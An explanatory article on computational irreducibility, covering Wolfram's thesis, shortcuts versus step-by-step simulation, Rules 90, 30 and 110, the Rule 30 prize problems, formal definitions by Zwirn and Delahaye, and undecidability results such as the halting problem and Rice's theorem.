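# Computational irreducibility: when a system can be predicted without simulating it step by step

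## What it means to predict a process without running it

A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its later states with substantially less computation than it takes to follow the process step by step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram had formulated the idea by 1984, while he was studying very simple computer programs whose output looked too complicated for any formula. Philosophers and computer scientists still argue about how widely it applies. Most textbook science deals with processes that can be predicted with much less computation. For example, astronomers can find the position of an idealised planet in the year 3000 by putting the date into an equation, without calculating the orbits in between.

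The state of a system is the full list of facts that determine what it does next. A rule turns one state into the next, and each application of the rule is a step. For example, the state of a clock with only an hour hand is a number from 1 to 12. Its rule is "add one, and after 12 go back to 1", and it takes one step an hour.

Anyone who knows the rule and the starting state can predict such a system by step-by-step simulation, applying the rule once for each step the system takes. A shortcut is a method for which the amount of computation grows more slowly with the number of steps than it does for step-by-step simulation. The clock has a shortcut because dividing the number of hours by 12 and keeping the remainder gives the hand's position. A million divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 4, so a million hours after pointing to 12, the hand will point to 4. This prediction is exact, meaning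 that it gives the full state, and it takes one division instead of a million additions.

### Counting the cost

How much computation a shortcut saves over step-by-step simulation depends on how the computation each method needs grows. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022), a philosophical critique of Wolfram's idea, uses the example of a population that starts from a single bacterium. No bacterium ever dies, and each one splits into two in every generation. The problem is to find the number of bacteria after n generations.

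The most literal method is to follow each bacterium and add one to the total whenever one splits. This takes one addition in the first generation, two in the second, four in the third, and 2^n − 1 in total after n generations. A less literal method is to double the total once per generation without tracking individuals, which takes n operations. A third method is to compute 2^n by repeated squaring, without going through the generations one by one. Squaring 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, and the next two squarings give 256 and 65,536. Each squaring doubles the exponent, so six squarings reach 2^64. When n is not a power of two, the method also needs a few multiplications by 2. The number of multiplications grows roughly as the base-2 logarithm of n, which is the number of times one has to double 1 to reach n.

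| Generations | Adding one per bacterium | Doubling the total | Repeated squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 | 4 |
| 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | 64 | 6 |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | 1,000 | 14 |

A computer that does a billion additions a second would need about 585 years to get through 64 generations by the first method. A computer a thousand times faster would need seven months. But a thousand is about 2^10, so in any fixed amount of time the faster machine gets only ten generations further. It still performs every addition, only sooner. The definition in *Computational Irreducibility*, an entry in the online mathematics encyclopedia MathWorld, also distinguishes a shortcut from faster hardware, which only reduces the elapsed time.

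For the same reason, computer scientists who compare methods mostly ignore constant factors and look at growth. But growth only determines which method is faster for large n. In short runs, a method whose number of operations grows more slowly can still take longer. Tabatabaei Ghomi adds a wasteful version of the doubling method, which does more operations than the plain version, although the number grows at the same rate. Up to generation ten, even counting individuals is quicker than this wasteful version.

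The number of steps also depends on what we choose to count as one operation. The logarithm in the third method counts multiplications, but 2^1000 has 302 digits, and multiplying numbers of that length by hand takes many single-digit operations. If we count those instead, the number of steps in any method that writes out the whole answer must grow at least in proportion to n, because the length of the answer does. Wolfram makes a related point in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), that a formula does not give an instant answer, because evaluating it is also a computation and normally takes at least as many steps as its input has digits.

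### Four questions about one process

Predicting a process can mean determining its exact state at step n, one property of that state, the probability of some outcome, or the process's eventual behavior. These tasks can require very different amounts of computation.

After 64 generations there are exactly 18,446,744,073,709,551,616 bacteria. The last digits of powers of two repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6, so you can find the last digit of this number from the remainder after dividing the generation number by four. The same method gives 6 as the last digit after a billion generations, although the full number has about 300 million digits.

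If each bacterium instead has a one-in-four chance of dying before it can split, the exact population depends on luck and cannot be computed in advance. The probability that the whole line has died out is still easy to compute. After one generation it is 1/4. After two it is 1/4 (the founder died) plus 3/4 × 1/16 (the founder split, and then both daughters died), or about 0.30. Each further generation takes one more calculation of the same kind, however many bacteria there are by then.

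The probability that the line eventually dies out is exactly 1/3, the smaller solution of the equation q = 1/4 + (3/4)q². Finding it requires no simulation.

Langton's ant is harder to predict. It is a marker that moves over an endless grid of squares, all white at the start. It turns left on a white square and right on a black one, then flips the square's colour and moves forward one square. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) reports that the ant wanders in an apparently random way for about 10,000 steps, then repeats a 104-step pattern forever, building a straight road. According to the paper, nobody can predict this from the rule without simulating it. Once the road has begun, though, anyone who has simulated the ant up to that point can find its position at step one billion with a division. So a process may have a known shortcut for only part of its history.

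Questions about a process's eventual fate, such as whether a pattern will ever die out, are also difficult because simulation may never answer them. If the rule and starting state are known, running n steps always gives the state at step n. But a pattern may still be alive after a million steps, and the run doesn't show whether it will survive the next one. Wolfram (1985) points out in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that there is in general no upper limit on how long one may have to wait for the answer.

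### Wolfram's claim

That paper contains the first of Wolfram's two main statements of irreducibility. It compares a theorist's computation of what a physical system will do with the computation the system itself carries out as it passes from state to state. To predict the outcome before the system reaches it, the theorist needs a more sophisticated computation than the system's. But theorists use computers, which are themselves physical systems, and a computer can determine the outcome of its own run only by completing it. Wolfram therefore argued that irreducibility occurs in every physical system that can act as a computer, and that for such systems "no general predictive procedure is possible".

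Wolfram listed a few systems that can be turned into computers, among them electric circuits and networks of chemical reactions, but conceded that the constructions for doing so are "arcane". The claim that irreducibility is common in nature began as a conjecture. He called it the paper's "thesis" and wrote that reducible processes "may well be the exception rather than the rule". The paper showed seven patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that one fixed rule updates at every step, each cell according to its neighbours. He called the last four patterns "probably" irreducible.

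By 2002 Wolfram had dropped most of his hedges. He wrote that where irreducibility exists, prediction means going through "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself". He expected irreducibility nearly everywhere because of what he called the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other's, including those of the people and machines trying to predict it. Only systems with repetitive or nested behaviour (patterns made of smaller copies of themselves) would reliably be exceptions. Predicting an irreducible system takes far more computation than predicting a simple one. The number one million has only 20 binary digits, and the work of finding a simple system's state at step one million is roughly proportional to that number of digits, while for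 an irreducible system one has to follow the million steps.

The best argument in the book concerns universal systems, which can carry out any computation that any computer can, given the right starting state. If a device could systematically outrun a universal system, the universal system could emulate that device, so the device would have to outrun itself. This counts against a single method that beats the system in every case. It does not show that any particular run lacks a shortcut, nor does it support the further claim that universality is widespread. Tabatabaei Ghomi fairly objects that Wolfram gives no formal proof and never makes precise what "as many steps" means. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) later supplied a formal definition, but according to Zwirn, as of 2023 nobody had rigorously shown that Langton's ant satisfies it.

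Proofs that a process is irreducible are scarce because they must rule out every faster method, including those nobody has thought of yet. Wolfram acknowledged in his 2002 book that decades of work had produced almost no firm results of this kind, and that new algorithms had several times made computations far faster than anyone expected.

Wolfram's latest attempt, *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (January 2026), avoids the problem by looking only at tiny programs. He ran all 4,096 machines of one very small type of Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Some of these machines stop with an answer for every input, and between them they compute 189 different functions. For eight of these functions, the fastest machine in the collection takes time that grows as 2n², where n is the number of digits in the input. Because he checked every machine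 in the collection, this proves that none of them is faster, though a larger machine might be.

### Four ideas that are easy to confuse

Discussions of irreducibility often slide between four claims:

- No closed formula: nobody can write the state at step n as one fixed expression, a notion that Zwirn considers vague until someone specifies which operations the expression may contain.
- No faster algorithm: every method of finding the state at step n costs about as much as step-by-step simulation, which is what irreducibility means.
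- Undecidability: no single algorithm gives the right answer to every question of a certain class, such as whether a given pattern will ever die out.
- Chaos: tiny errors in the starting state grow until they spoil the forecast.

The bacteria example shows why lacking a formula differs from being irreducible. Even without the formula 2^n, doubling the total takes far less computation than counting individual bacteria. Undecidability differs from both because it concerns what happens over unlimited time. A question about a definite step can always be answered in a finite time, though that time may be too long to be practical. Chaos makes prediction hard because the starting state can't be measured perfectly. An irreducible process takes a lot of computation to predict even when its starting state is known exactly, and some chaotic systems, as Wolfram notes, do have formulas.

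### Levels of description

The methods that took less computation worked because they tracked only the total number of bacteria, whereas the first method tracked each one. A level of description is a choice of which facts to keep and which to ignore, and much of what looks unpredictable at one level is orderly at another.

The standard example is a gas. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, which collide constantly, and a full description would give each one's position and velocity. Temperature replaces most of this detail with a single number, proportional to the molecules' average kinetic energy. A huge number of molecular arrangements have the same temperature, and for many purposes the differences between them don't matter. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates pressure p, volume V and temperature T (n is now the amount of gas, and R is a constant). If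 a sealed, rigid tank of gas is heated from 300 to 330 kelvin, we can use the law to predict that its pressure will rise by 10 percent, without tracking any molecules.

Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, uses this case to call Wolfram's message misleading. He argues that irreducibility "is not absolute" and reflects a failure to find the relevant variables. He is right that a process can be hopeless to predict in detail but simple in bulk. But the gas law describes only the bulk behavior, and does not reduce the computation needed to predict the molecules' exact positions. Wolfram also ended his 1985 paper by allowing that "some questions answerable by simpler computations may still be formulated". Tabatabaei Ghomi gives a better account, in which prediction comes in degrees of precision, certainty and reach, and irreducibility rules it out only at the very top of the scale, where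 no working scientist operates.

Discarding details does not by itself make a system predictable. Describing the litre of air by the position of a single molecule is an even more drastic simplification than describing it by temperature, but that position isn't enough to predict the molecule's next one, which also depends on its velocity and on collisions with its neighbours. Pressure, volume and temperature are useful because a rule connects them without reference to the discarded details.

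## Rule 90 and Rule 30: a pattern with a formula and one without

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white, that extends endlessly in both directions. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its current colour and those of its two immediate neighbours. There are 256 possible rules for choosing the new colour. When Rule 90 starts from a single black cell, a short calculation by hand gives the colour of a distant cell in its pattern. Rule 30 is just as short to state, but in more than forty years nobody has found a shortcut for calculating the centre column of its pattern.

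### How the rules get their numbers

Here 1 means black and 0 means white. Three neighbouring cells can be coloured in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and a rule gives the middle cell's new colour for each. Each of these eight new colours can be black or white, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Wolfram numbers the rules by listing the eight colourings in descending order, from 111 to 000, and writing the new colour beneath each one. The row of new colours, read as a binary number, is the rule's number.

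| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place value | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| New colour, Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New colour, Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For Rule 90 the sum is 64 + 16 + 8 + 2, and for Rule 30 it is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2. The two rules differ in only two of the eight entries.

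Each table reduces to one logical expression. XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and OR gives 1 when at least one is. Rule 90 is left XOR right, so the cell's own colour doesn't matter. Rule 30 is left XOR (centre OR right).

Here are the first four steps of each from one black cell:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `000010000` | `000010000` |
| 1 | `000101000` | `000111000` |
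| 2 | `001000100` | `001100100` |
| 3 | `010101010` | `011011110` |
| 4 | `100000001` | `110010001` |

For example, the centre cell of Rule 30 at step 1 is black, with black cells on both sides. Centre OR right is 1, and the left cell is also 1. 1 XOR 1 is 0, so the centre cell turns white at step 2.

### The formula for Rule 90

The formula comes from a version of the rule in which cells can hold any whole number and each cell's new value is the sum of its two neighbours' old values. If the pattern starts from a single 1, the value in a cell is the number of routes to it from the starting cell, where a route moves one place left or right at every step. A route of n steps with k moves to the right has n − k moves to the left, so it ends at position 2k − n, with negative positions to the left of the centre. There are C(n, k) such routes, the number of ways to choose which k of the n moves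 go right. These numbers make up Pascal's triangle, in which every entry is the sum of the two above it.

XOR is addition that keeps track only of whether the result is odd or even. So the pattern of Rule 90 is Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers black, the even numbers white, and an extra white cell between neighbouring entries. The triangle's row for n = 4 is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Only the two ends are odd, so step 4 has two black cells, one four places to each side of the centre.

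At step 1,000 with k = 8, C(1000, 8) has 20 digits, but we only need to know whether it is odd. By Lucas' theorem, C(n, k) is odd exactly when n has a 1 in every binary position where k has a 1. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) also applies this theorem to Rule 30.

- 1,000 in binary is 1111101000.
- 8 in binary is 0000001000.

The only 1 in the binary form of 8 lines up with a 1 in the binary form of 1,000, so C(1000, 8) is odd and the cell at position 2 × 8 − 1,000, 984 places left of the centre, is black. For k = 4, the 1 lines up with a 0, so C(1000, 4) is even and the cell 992 places left of the centre is white.

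The binary digits matter because Rule 90 can be run in leaps. After two steps, a cell is the XOR of the cell two places to its left, the cell two places to its right, and two copies of its own old colour. The two copies cancel, so one leap can replace both steps by setting each cell to the XOR of the cells two places away on either side. Two of these leaps combine into a leap of length 4, and so on through all the powers of two. Since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, six leaps replace a thousand steps. Each leap replaces every black cell with two, which leaves 64 black cells in a pattern 2,001 cells wide. Choosing left for every leap except the one of length 8 leads to position −984 again.

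Simulating the same thousand steps takes about a million cell updates, because the pattern gets two cells wider at every step and the total number of updates, 3 + 5 + 7 + …, grows as the square of the number of steps. The binary test compares ten pairs of digits. For step one million, it would compare twenty pairs, while simulation would take about a trillion updates. Producing the whole row at step n still requires writing down 2n + 1 cells. According to Zwirn and Delahaye, computing that row directly takes on the order of n operations, compared with n² for simulation.

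### Why the method fails for Rule 30

We can count routes in Rule 90 because each black cell contributes independently of the others, so the pattern from two black cells is the XOR of the patterns each would produce alone. This isn't true of Rule 30. There, a cell turns black if, out of itself and its two neighbours, it alone is black (010) or only its right neighbour is (001). If these contributions were independent, they would cancel when both cells are black, but 011 also gives black.

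Rule 30 can be written as p + q + r + qr in arithmetic modulo 2 (which keeps only whether a number is odd or even), where p, q and r are the left, centre and right cells. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, pointed out that the difficulty comes entirely from the product qr. Without it, the rule would be p + q + r, or Rule 150, which has the same kind of shortcuts as Rule 90. Rule 150's centre column is always black. In the column next to the centre, a cell is black if its row number, counting the starting row as row 1, ends in an odd number of zeros when written in binary.

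Parts of Rule 30's pattern do have formulas. Each diagonal line of cells parallel to the edge of the pattern eventually repeats, and Nersissian worked out formulas for several of these diagonals. On the eighth diagonal from the right, counting the edge as the first, the cell at step n is black when either one or all three of these numbers are odd: C(n + 10, 14), C(n + 1, 9) and C(n, 16). At step 1,000 only C(1001, 9) is odd, so the cell 993 places to the right of the centre is black. This calculation takes three comparisons of binary digits and is about as easy as predicting a cell in Rule 90.

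The centre column crosses every diagonal. Its cell at step n lies on diagonal n + 1 from the right, so each new cell needs the formula for a new diagonal. Nersissian stresses that finding such a formula takes work beyond evaluating it, and he puts no useful limit on that work. He also proved that diagonal m on this side has a period of at least about m/2, so the diagonals become steadily less repetitive as m increases.

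The centre column of Rule 30 begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The only known general way to continue the list is to run the rule. To find the cell at step n, one can skip the cells that cannot influence it, but that still leaves a diamond of about n²/2 cells, so the work grows as the square of n. In 2019 Wolfram's desktop computer took a little under 0.4 seconds to compute the first 100,000 cells of the column. Ten times as many cells take a hundred times as long, so a billion would have taken the same machine more than a year.

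### The three prize problems

In October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column, or $10,000 each according to Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram Announces $30,000 in Prizes in Rule 30 Contest*:

1. Does the column always remain non-periodic?
2. Does each colour occur equally often on average?
3. Does finding the nth cell take at least an amount of computation proportional to n?

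As of September 2026 there appears to be no accepted solution to any of them, from people or from AI systems.

On Problem 1, computation shows that the column does not settle into repetition within its first billion steps, but this is limited evidence that it never will. Wolfram found a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then keeps a single colour for at least a million more. Rule 30's pattern has an orderly region on the left and a disorderly one to its right. Over about the first 100,000 steps, the boundary between them moved away from the centre at about a quarter of a cell per step. If a huge fluctuation ever carried the boundary back across the centre, the column might become periodic. Wolfram thinks this is very unlikely but knows no way to rule it out.

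Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic. Her proof uses the fact that Rule 30 can also be run sideways. If you know a cell, its right neighbour and the cell below it, you can recover its left neighbour, which is below XOR (centre OR right). Suppose two adjacent columns both repeated every p steps from step T onwards. Then the column to their left would do the same, and so would every column beyond it. But a column far enough to the left stays white for more than p steps after T, so if it repeated every p steps, it would stay white forever. This is impossible because the edge of the pattern is always black and eventually reaches that column. The reconstruction can't start from a single column, so Jen's theorem doesn't settle Problem 1.

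The newest partial result rules out the simplest kind of repetition. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that no column can become permanently black or permanently white if the pattern starts from a finite, non-zero number of black cells. If the centre column is white from some step onwards, the cells to its right determine the cells to its left. When the nearest black cell on the right is m places away, the cell m places to the left must be black, and so must every cell beyond it at an odd distance from the centre. This is impossible, because a pattern that starts with finitely many black cells has finitely many at every step. If the centre column were permanently black, the column to its left would have to be permanently white, which the same argument rules out.

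A proof of this kind has to use the OR in Rule 30, because running sideways isn't enough to rule out a constant column. Rule 90 can run sideways too, and if it starts with one black cell on each side of a white centre, the centre stays white forever. As Condrey acknowledges, part of his result was already implicit in Jen's theorems, which rule out a column that becomes permanently black. Whether a column can eventually repeat with period two, or any longer period, is still open. Condrey reports that the AI model Claude Opus 5 helped with drafting, scripts and references, and that he derived and checked the proofs without it.

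Others have claimed much stronger results. Das (2022), in *Rule 30*, announced an analytical solution to Problem 1. *Rule 30 Resolved* (2026), a self-published paper, has "unconditional convergence" in its title, but according to its summary the central result depends on "explicit stability and spectral gap conditions". Condrey still treated Problem 1 as open in September 2026, after both had appeared.

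On Problem 2, the first billion cells contain 500,025,038 black ones, 25,038 more than half. A fair coin tossed a billion times would be at least that far from an even split about one time in nine, so the surplus is unremarkable. Wolfram also found that each of the 4,194,304 possible strings of 22 black or white cells appears within the first 59 million steps.

If the starting row is random, with each cell coloured by a fair coin toss, the answer is easy to prove. Switching the left cell always switches the new cell, whatever the colours of the centre and right cells, so the new cell is also black with probability one half. Each new cell depends on a coin toss that does not affect any of the new cells to its right, so the whole new row is again a row of independent coin tosses. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) contains a version of this argument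 that wrongly allows the left cell to depend on the other two, though the conclusion is correct. But the prize problem concerns a single starting row with one black cell, and an average over all starting rows does not determine what happens from any one of them. Mathematicians have the same difficulty with π. They have known since the 1760s that its digits never settle into a repeating pattern, but nobody has proved that all digits are equally common.

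Problem 3 is the most closely related to irreducibility. Wolfram applied statistical tests, compression and neural networks to the column and found nothing that helped to predict it. The neural network attempts date from 2019 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about what the AI systems of 2026 could find. He expected that regularities in the two-dimensional pattern could reduce the amount of computation somewhat below n², but he knew of no method for which it grows as a smaller power of n.

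If the column became periodic, anyone who knew the period could find a distant cell by division, as with the clock. So a "yes" to Problem 3 would imply a "yes" to Problem 1. A "no" to Problem 2 would help much less with prediction. If black were slightly more common than white, one could compress the column by a fixed percentage, but the work needed to compute it would still grow in the same way.

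### What a proof of irreducibility would have to show

Even a "yes" to Problem 3 would not prove that the centre column is irreducible. In Wolfram's formal version, "yes" means that no machine can compute the nth cell for every n in time at most proportional to n. Simulation takes time proportional to n², so a method that took n^1.5 steps would be a shortcut but still consistent with a "yes". Wolfram calls the choice of n as the threshold "somewhat arbitrary".

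Ruling out every faster program is hard, even though mathematicians know that problems of almost any desired difficulty exist. For example, there are functions that a machine can compute in about n²(log n)² steps but no machine can compute in n² steps. Proving this about a particular function that was not designed to be hard is much more difficult. According to Wolfram, almost all the explicit lower bounds now known come from counting information, as in the case where a machine needs about log n steps just to read the digits of n.

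The claim also has to concern one program that works for every n, because for any single n the fastest program just prints the answer, which for the centre column is one digit. This rules out two definitions of irreducibility that Zwirn and Delahaye rejected. One measures the length of the shortest program for each state, and the other measures how long that program takes to run. Both would fail for the centre column, because a program that prints a single 0 or 1 is short and fast, even if it is hard to know which digit to print. Zwirn and Delahaye concluded that irreducibility lies in how the states of a sequence depend on one another.

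Their own definition starts from listing machines. Let f(n) be the state of a process after n steps, or any other quantity that depends on a whole number n. A listing machine for f (they call it an E-Turing machine, for "enumerating") receives n and writes out f(1), f(2), ..., f(n). A machine that simulates the process step by step is a listing machine. Their simulation of an elementary automaton takes about n³ steps on a Turing machine with one tape, because the reading head must travel back and forth between the old row and the new one. It takes about n² steps with two tapes, so they compare machines with two or more tapes.

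A definition of irreducibility that required every method to write out the exact states would be too strict. For example, a program could run Rule 30 with black and white exchanged, then swap the colours back at the end. It may never write down an actual row before the last one, yet it saves no work. Zwirn and Delahaye therefore allow approximations. An approximation of a listing machine writes a series of stand-ins, each of which a second machine can quickly convert into the corresponding f(i). "Quickly" means in roughly no more time than the best method for f takes per step on average. For the colour-swapped program, converting a row of 2n + 1 cells takes about n operations. If no method for Rule 30 can reach row n in fewer than about n² operations, the average step also takes about n operations, so this program counts as an approximation.

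The limit on conversion time comes from *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn 2013), which revised the original definition. That definition required the conversion to take a vanishing share of an average step's time. This is impossible when the rows keep getting wider, because writing out row n takes about n operations.

The definition involves two requirements. The first is that no method finds f(n) faster than the best listing machine. The second is that every method passes near all the intermediate states, meaning that it is built on an approximation of a listing machine. Zwirn and Delahaye define irreducibility by the second requirement.

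The functions 3^n and n! show how the demands differ. Repeated squaring finds 3^n quickly and skips most of the smaller powers, so 3^n fails both demands. The factorial n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Zwirn argues that a natural program needs about n multiplications to compute it but can do them in any order. The program could multiply the even numbers together, then the odd ones, and combine the results without computing 5! or 6!. If we count only multiplications, n! seems to have no faster route, but many routes avoid the intermediate values.

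Zwirn then offers a function that seems to have no shortcut. It adds the first binary digit of 3^1, the second of 3^2, the third of 3^3 and so on up to the nth of 3^n, then returns the first binary digit of the sum. It seems that any program has to compute all the earlier sums to find the last one.

Zwirn and Delahaye's main theorem is that the requirement about the path implies the requirement about speed. Suppose f is irreducible. By definition, any machine that computes f writes stand-ins for the values f(i) along the way. Take such a machine and change it so that whenever it writes a stand-in, it converts it to f(i) and prints the result. The new machine is a listing machine. Each of its n conversions takes at most about one nth of the time that the best method needs for f(n), so together they increase the running time by at most a constant factor. If the original machine were fundamentally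 faster than the best listing machine, the new one would be too, which is a contradiction.

In the 2013 paper, Zwirn calls a function strongly irreducible if the requirement about the path holds for every n, and irreducible if it holds for infinitely many n. The weaker definition allows for some values being easy to find. If we alternate the cells of Rule 30's centre column with a constant 1, every second value is trivial to find, but it would be odd to call the whole sequence easy for that reason. Zwirn also has to assume that the function has a fastest program, up to a constant factor. This is false for some artificially constructed problems, because for any program that solves them, another is much faster.

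The theorem does not identify which processes are irreducible, and there is little evidence on that question. In 2011 Zwirn and Delahaye listed several candidates, among them 2^n written in decimal, n!, the nth prime number, Rule 30 and Rule 110, a universal elementary automaton. At least the first seems not to be irreducible. Writing out all the powers from 2^1 to 2^n takes on the order of n² digits, but repeated squaring, combined with a fast method for multiplying long numbers, finds 2^n alone in far fewer operations. It therefore fails the speed requirement, and by Zwirn and Delahaye's own theorem a function that fails that requirement cannot be irreducible.

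Zwirn's later candidates are more carefully chosen. One of them counts how many of the first n strings of 0s and 1s have some property that a computer can check. For some properties, there may be no alternative to checking every string. Others have a shortcut, such as counting the even numbers up to n with one division. Zwirn offers no proof for any candidate, and in 2023 he still listed the irreducibility of Rule 110 as yet to be demonstrated. Rule 30 remains a candidate because people have looked for a shortcut and failed to find one. Attempts to find a coarser rule for its pattern have also failed.

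However, a system can appear irreducible even when it has a shortcut. Zwirn's 2013 paper describes an experiment in which Reisinger and colleagues translated a game with predictable rules into an equivalent form that appeared irreducible. Any shortcut in the original game must still exist in the translation, but it is no longer easy to see.

### Computational sourcehood

Krumm and Müller proposed a related idea, computational sourcehood, while studying whether free choice is compatible with determinism. Clech (2026), in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, summarises it roughly as the claim that reproducing what a process does requires a representation that preserves the process's structure. In other words, a perfect predictor would have to contain a working copy of what it predicts, though the copy need not look like the original. Krumm and Müller compare Turing machines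 by which ones can simulate which others.

Krumm and Müller distinguish sourcehood from irreducibility alone because a process with no faster substitute might still have an equally slow one that works quite differently, as the factorial illustrates. A predictor could use that substitute and contain nothing resembling the process. Sourcehood rules this out. Zwirn and Delahaye's requirement about the path does too, but it concerns the values that a machine writes along the way, whereas sourcehood concerns the structure of the machine that produces them.

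Computational irreducibility matters for free will because if nobody can predict a decision without a working copy of the process that makes it, the decision still originates in that kind of process, even in a deterministic world. Clech objects that this is not enough for free agency, because earlier causes may completely fix what a process does even if it is impossible to predict without simulating it. Rule 30 is an example of earlier causes fixing an outcome, since its rule and its single black starting cell determine every colour in the centre column.

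## Rule 110 and the Game of Life: simple rules that can run any program

Mathematicians can prove more about predicting Rule 110 and the Game of Life than about predicting Rule 30. Rule 110 is another elementary cellular automaton, while the Game of Life, which John Conway devised in 1970, runs on a two-dimensional grid. Both are universal, meaning they can run any program, so known limits on what computers can work out also limit what anyone can work out about them.

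### How Rule 110 runs a program

Under Rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. Every other cell keeps its colour. Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that this rule is universal, meaning that it can run any program. Cook developed the proof while working as Wolfram's assistant and published it in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004).

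Cook built a cyclic tag system out of cells rather than building a Turing machine directly. A cyclic tag system is a simpler kind of computer that can emulate any Turing machine. It has a row of letters, each Y or N, and a fixed list of words that it goes through in a cycle. At each step it removes the first letter of the row. If that letter was Y, it adds the current word to the end of the row, and if it was N, it adds nothing. Then it moves on to the next word. For example, if the list is YY, N and the row starts as Y, the row becomes YY, then YN, then NYY, then YY.

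To emulate this, Cook used gliders, small structures that travel across a repeating background. The middle of his starting row encodes the letters. A pattern on the right repeats the list of words and sends each word towards the letters as a group of gliders. When a word reaches the next letter, it passes through if the letter is Y and is destroyed if the letter is N. Gliders from a repeating pattern on the left then fix the new letters in place.

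In the version of the encoding on Wolfram Science, the website of Wolfram's 2002 book, each block is more than 3,000 cells wide. The two repeating patterns go on forever, so the proof does not cover rows that start with finitely many black cells.

Whether a system computes something also depends on how the input is translated into a starting state and how the resulting state is translated back into an output. If the program that prepares the starting row had already worked out the answer, Rule 110 would contribute nothing. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) therefore requires the translation to be simpler than the computation. It proves that Rule 110 meets this condition with a translation that takes polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the length of the input.

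### Gliders in the Game of Life

Each cell in Life is live or dead and has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead in the next step, usually called a generation.

The glider in Life has five live cells. Here 1 means live:

| Row | Generation 0 | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 |
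|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `0100` | `0000` | `0000` | `0000` | `0000` |
| 2 | `0010` | `1010` | `0010` | `0100` | `0010` |
| 3 | `1110` | `0110` | `1010` | `0011` | `0001` |
| 4 | `0000` | `0100` | `0110` | `0110` | `0111` |

At generation 4 the live cells have the same arrangement as at generation 0, but one cell further right and one further down. The rule is the same everywhere on the grid, so the glider repeats this move every four generations. After a million generations it will be 250,000 cells to the right and 250,000 down. We can calculate this with one division because we describe the glider by its position, its direction and one of four phases, instead of by the states of all the cells.

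This description holds only while the glider has empty space around it. Nothing in Life spreads faster than one cell per generation, so a glider whose nearest live neighbour is 1,000 cells away will travel undisturbed for at least 500 generations. After a collision, the formula no longer applies, and we have to simulate the individual cells to find out what happens. Collisions can create new objects as well as destroy old ones, as the review *Emergence* (2025) describes.

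These collisions make Life universal. A "gun" is a pattern that emits gliders at regular intervals, and a stream of gliders can carry a message in which a glider means 1 and a gap means 0. Two gliders that meet at a right angle can destroy each other. If a gun's steady stream crosses a message in this way, the gun's gliders get through only where the message has gaps, so the stream then carries the message with 0s and 1s swapped. Life players can build a computer from logic gates of this kind, as engineers do. Gosper (1984), in *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces*, cites a design for a Turing machine in Life by Berlekamp, Conway and Guy.

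### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, we could use it to write a program D that takes the text of any program p and checks whether p stops when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if p stops, and stops if p runs forever. Given its own text, D would stop exactly when it doesn't stop, so the algorithm can't exist.

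Cook's *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009) shows how to turn any Turing machine into a starting row for Rule 110. From that row, the string 01101001101000 eventually appears if and only if the Turing machine stops. Whether this string will ever appear from a given starting row is therefore undecidable, because an algorithm that could always tell would solve the halting problem. The question has to be about a string because Rule 110 itself never stops, as *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) points out.

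Some questions about Life are undecidable for the same reason. A designer can build a computer in Life that destroys itself completely when its program stops, so no algorithm can tell for every finite pattern whether it will die out.

Undecidability applies only to the whole class of starting states. For any single starting state, either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" gives the right answer, even if we don't know which.

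### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends Turing's result to almost everything about what programs compute. If some programs compute a function with a given property, such as returning 0 for every input, and others do not, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its function has that property.

To see why, suppose a program that never answers lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead.) To find out whether a program p stops, write a new program that runs p and then computes some function that has the property. The new program has the property exactly when p stops. An algorithm for recognising the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

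The theorem does not cover a program's length or speed, since two programs of different length and speed can compute the same function. For example, running a program for 1,000 steps shows whether it stops within that limit. The theorem also allows a checker that is right about many programs and returns "don't know" for the rest, and it doesn't rule out proofs about one particular program or rule.

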